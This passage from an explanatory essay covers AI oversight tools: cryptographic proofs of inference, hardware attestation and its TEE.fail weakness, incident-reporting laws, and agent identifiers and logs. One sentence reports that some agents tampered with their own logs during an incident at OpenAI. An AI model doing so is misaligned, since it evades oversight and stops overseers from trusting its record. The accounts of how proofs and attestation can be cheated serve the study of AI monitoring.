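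Methods that check only part of the calculation need less computing. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the server commits to all its intermediate results and then reveals a few that the checker picks at random. Committing took 5.8 milliseconds for a model on which zkLLM took 388 seconds to produce a full proof. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) produces proofs for randomly chosen layers of a model. It has handled a model with 70 billion parameters, but only in a single run with test settings.

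Hardware attestation relies on a secret key that the manufacturer puts into each processor. When the server starts, the processor hashes the software and weights it loads, then signs the hashes with the key. A customer checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the hashes with those in the audit report. The customer's encrypted connection ends inside the protected part of the machine, so the answers must come from there. The secure enclaves that examiners have tried for confidential testing work in much the same way. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* describes a related use, in which users' data is readable only on servers that can be shown to be trustworthy.

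| Method | Model in the test | Cost | What remains unproved |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlashProve | 400.7 billion parameters, about 16 billion of them used for each token | About 70 to 95 times normal computing | By default, all but one token of the answer |
| Sable | 32 billion parameters, open weights | 41 to 50 times normal computing | That the whole-number version is as good as the original |
| Revealing random parts | 7 billion parameters | Milliseconds, plus about 3.4 MB of data per proof | The parts that stay closed |
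| Hardware attestation | 8 billion parameters on one chip | Under 3% less output when busy, up to 16% longer wait for the first token | That nobody has broken into the chip |

The range for FlashProve comes from Pogorelec (2026), *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. Even a 50-fold increase may be affordable when a decision matters. Solberg puts the cost of a proof at 6.4 cents for a request of 4,096 tokens, so the hospital could get one for each of its 900 applicants for about $58. For a chatbot with 100 million uses, proofs at the same price would cost $6.4 million. The company could save money by proving a random 1% of answers, provided it couldn't predict which ones.

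Sable isn't zero-knowledge, and about 20,000 proofs would be enough to leak a closed model's weights, so it suits tools built on open-weight models. FlashProve hides the weights but, according to Solberg, doesn't check how the model made its random choices. It also can't detect when a provider has cut an answer short.

Both systems prove the output of the whole-number version, which isn't quite the model that companies normally run. Sable's version would produce a different next token from the original at about 14% of positions. An auditor would therefore have to test the whole-number version, and the company would have to run that version for its customers.

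*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) tries to avoid this by checking samples of the ordinary calculation, with an allowance for rounding. But at the default settings, a provider could get just under half of the calculation wrong on every answer and still pass. One such proof took 450 seconds for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters.

Attestation takes much less computation but requires trust in the chip maker. It also assumes that the person with the machine can't tamper with it, which is a weak assumption when that person works for the company under suspicion. In October 2025, researchers showed that an attack called TEE.fail could extract secret keys from protected Intel and AMD processors with equipment that cost less than $1,000. A company with such keys could forge the signatures. This is one reason the highest assurance level for audits includes tests of the hardware.

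Even a perfect proof covers only the calculation. It would show the clerk that the audited model answered "no" to a certain text, but not that the text was the clerk's real CV, that the hospital followed the answer, or that the model treats women fairly.

### Incident reports

Problems that tests missed may appear once people use a system, so several laws require companies to report serious incidents. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* compares the American rules.

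| Rule | Start | Normal deadline | Shorter deadlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, frontier developers | January 2026 | 15 days | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York, frontier developers | January 2027 | 72 hours | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| EU Code of Practice, models with systemic risk | August 2025 | 15 days | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for serious security breaches, 10 for deaths |
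| EU, high-risk systems such as recruitment tools | In practice, December 2027 | 15 days | 2 days for critical infrastructure or widespread violations, 10 for deaths |

New York's 72-hour deadline starts when the developer determines that an incident has happened, or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. A short deadline helps officials contain an attack, but the first report will often be wrong about the cause. New York requires only the date, why the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use. Failing to report can cost a company up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that.

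The definition of a reportable incident matters more than the deadline for reporting it. California requires a report of stolen frontier model weights only if the theft leads to death or injury, while the EU's Code requires one for the theft itself. The EU's approach seems better because officials can do much more about stolen weights before anyone gets hurt.

The public can't yet see how well these duties work. California keeps individual reports confidential, and its law doesn't call for anonymised yearly summaries until January 2027. New York's summaries begin a year later. The best indication so far is California's allegation that OpenAI acknowledged more incidents to investigators than it made public, though many of those incidents may not have been reportable.

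Volunteers also collect cases in the AI Incident Database, which lists more than a thousand, mostly from news stories. It is useful for finding out what can go wrong but not how often, because journalists write about unusual failures and nobody knows how many uses ended well.

Discrimination by a hiring tool is particularly unlikely to be reported, because each rejected applicant sees only their own rejection, which doesn't look like an accident. The EU's definition of a serious incident includes violations of laws that protect fundamental rights, and a hospital that discovers such a violation must tell the provider and the authorities. But to discover it, someone at the hospital first has to compare rejection rates across groups of applicants.

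### Identifiers and logs for agents

Agents make incidents harder to trace because they act on other people's websites and accounts. Epoch AI, for example, needed to know whose agents were probing its website and how to stop them.

*Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), by Alan Chan and colleagues, proposes three measures. An identifier would show people and other systems that they are dealing with an agent, and could link to information about the underlying system and who is responsible for it. Real-time monitoring would flag or block dangerous actions. Activity logs would record some of the agent's inputs and outputs so that investigators could later work out what happened.

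Criminals will leave off an AI agent's identifier or copy one from another agent. A digital signature from the agent's provider would make copying difficult. Websites could then refuse purchases or account changes by agents without a valid signature, which would give honest companies a reason to sign their agents. But a person who runs an open-weight model at home has no provider to sign for it, so a strict rule could shut out hobbyists, while a skilled attacker could avoid it by posing as a human visitor.

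Agents may also tamper with their own logs, as some did during the July incident at OpenAI. The log should therefore be on a system that the agent can't write to directly. Each entry can also include the hash of the one before it, so that if someone alters an old entry, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. These measures help protect recorded entries, but they can't reveal an action that the system never recorded.

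The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically. Providers and deployers must each keep the logs they control for at least six months.

### The privacy objection

People tell chatbots about their illnesses, their marriages and their politics. Stein and Dunlop (2024), in *Safe beyond sale*, favour much more monitoring after release, but they warn that government scanning of chats would limit political freedom, especially where politics is becoming more authoritarian. Some companies already scan conversations to catch state-backed hackers. A government could demand access to these systems and use them to search for its critics.

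This is a convincing objection to routine inspection of private conversations, but a much weaker one to other kinds of monitoring. Stein and Dunlop distinguish between information on who uses AI, how they use it and what harm results. A cloud company could report how many hospitals use a particular model without revealing any prompts. Britain's statistics office already receives anonymised payment data from card companies for a similar purpose. Stein and Dunlop also mention the option of monitoring usage only at businesses that run autonomous agents or work in high-risk industries.

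Recruitment is one of the easier cases because the hospital already has the applicants' CVs, and monitoring would examine the hospital's decisions, not anyone's private thoughts. The records are still sensitive, particularly if they include race or health, so the hospital should keep them and regularly send the regulator only the totals for each group. Totals can identify someone who is the only applicant in a group, so the hospital should combine very small groups. The regulator would ask for full records only after a complaint or a suspicious change in the figures.

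Privacy is also a reason to delete records early, but early deletion can hurt the people that monitoring is meant to protect. If the billing clerk complained after seven months, the hospital might have lawfully deleted the log that showed which version of the tool made the decision. It would make more sense to keep logs of hiring decisions until the time limit for discrimination claims has passed, though logs of ordinary chats rarely need to be kept that long.
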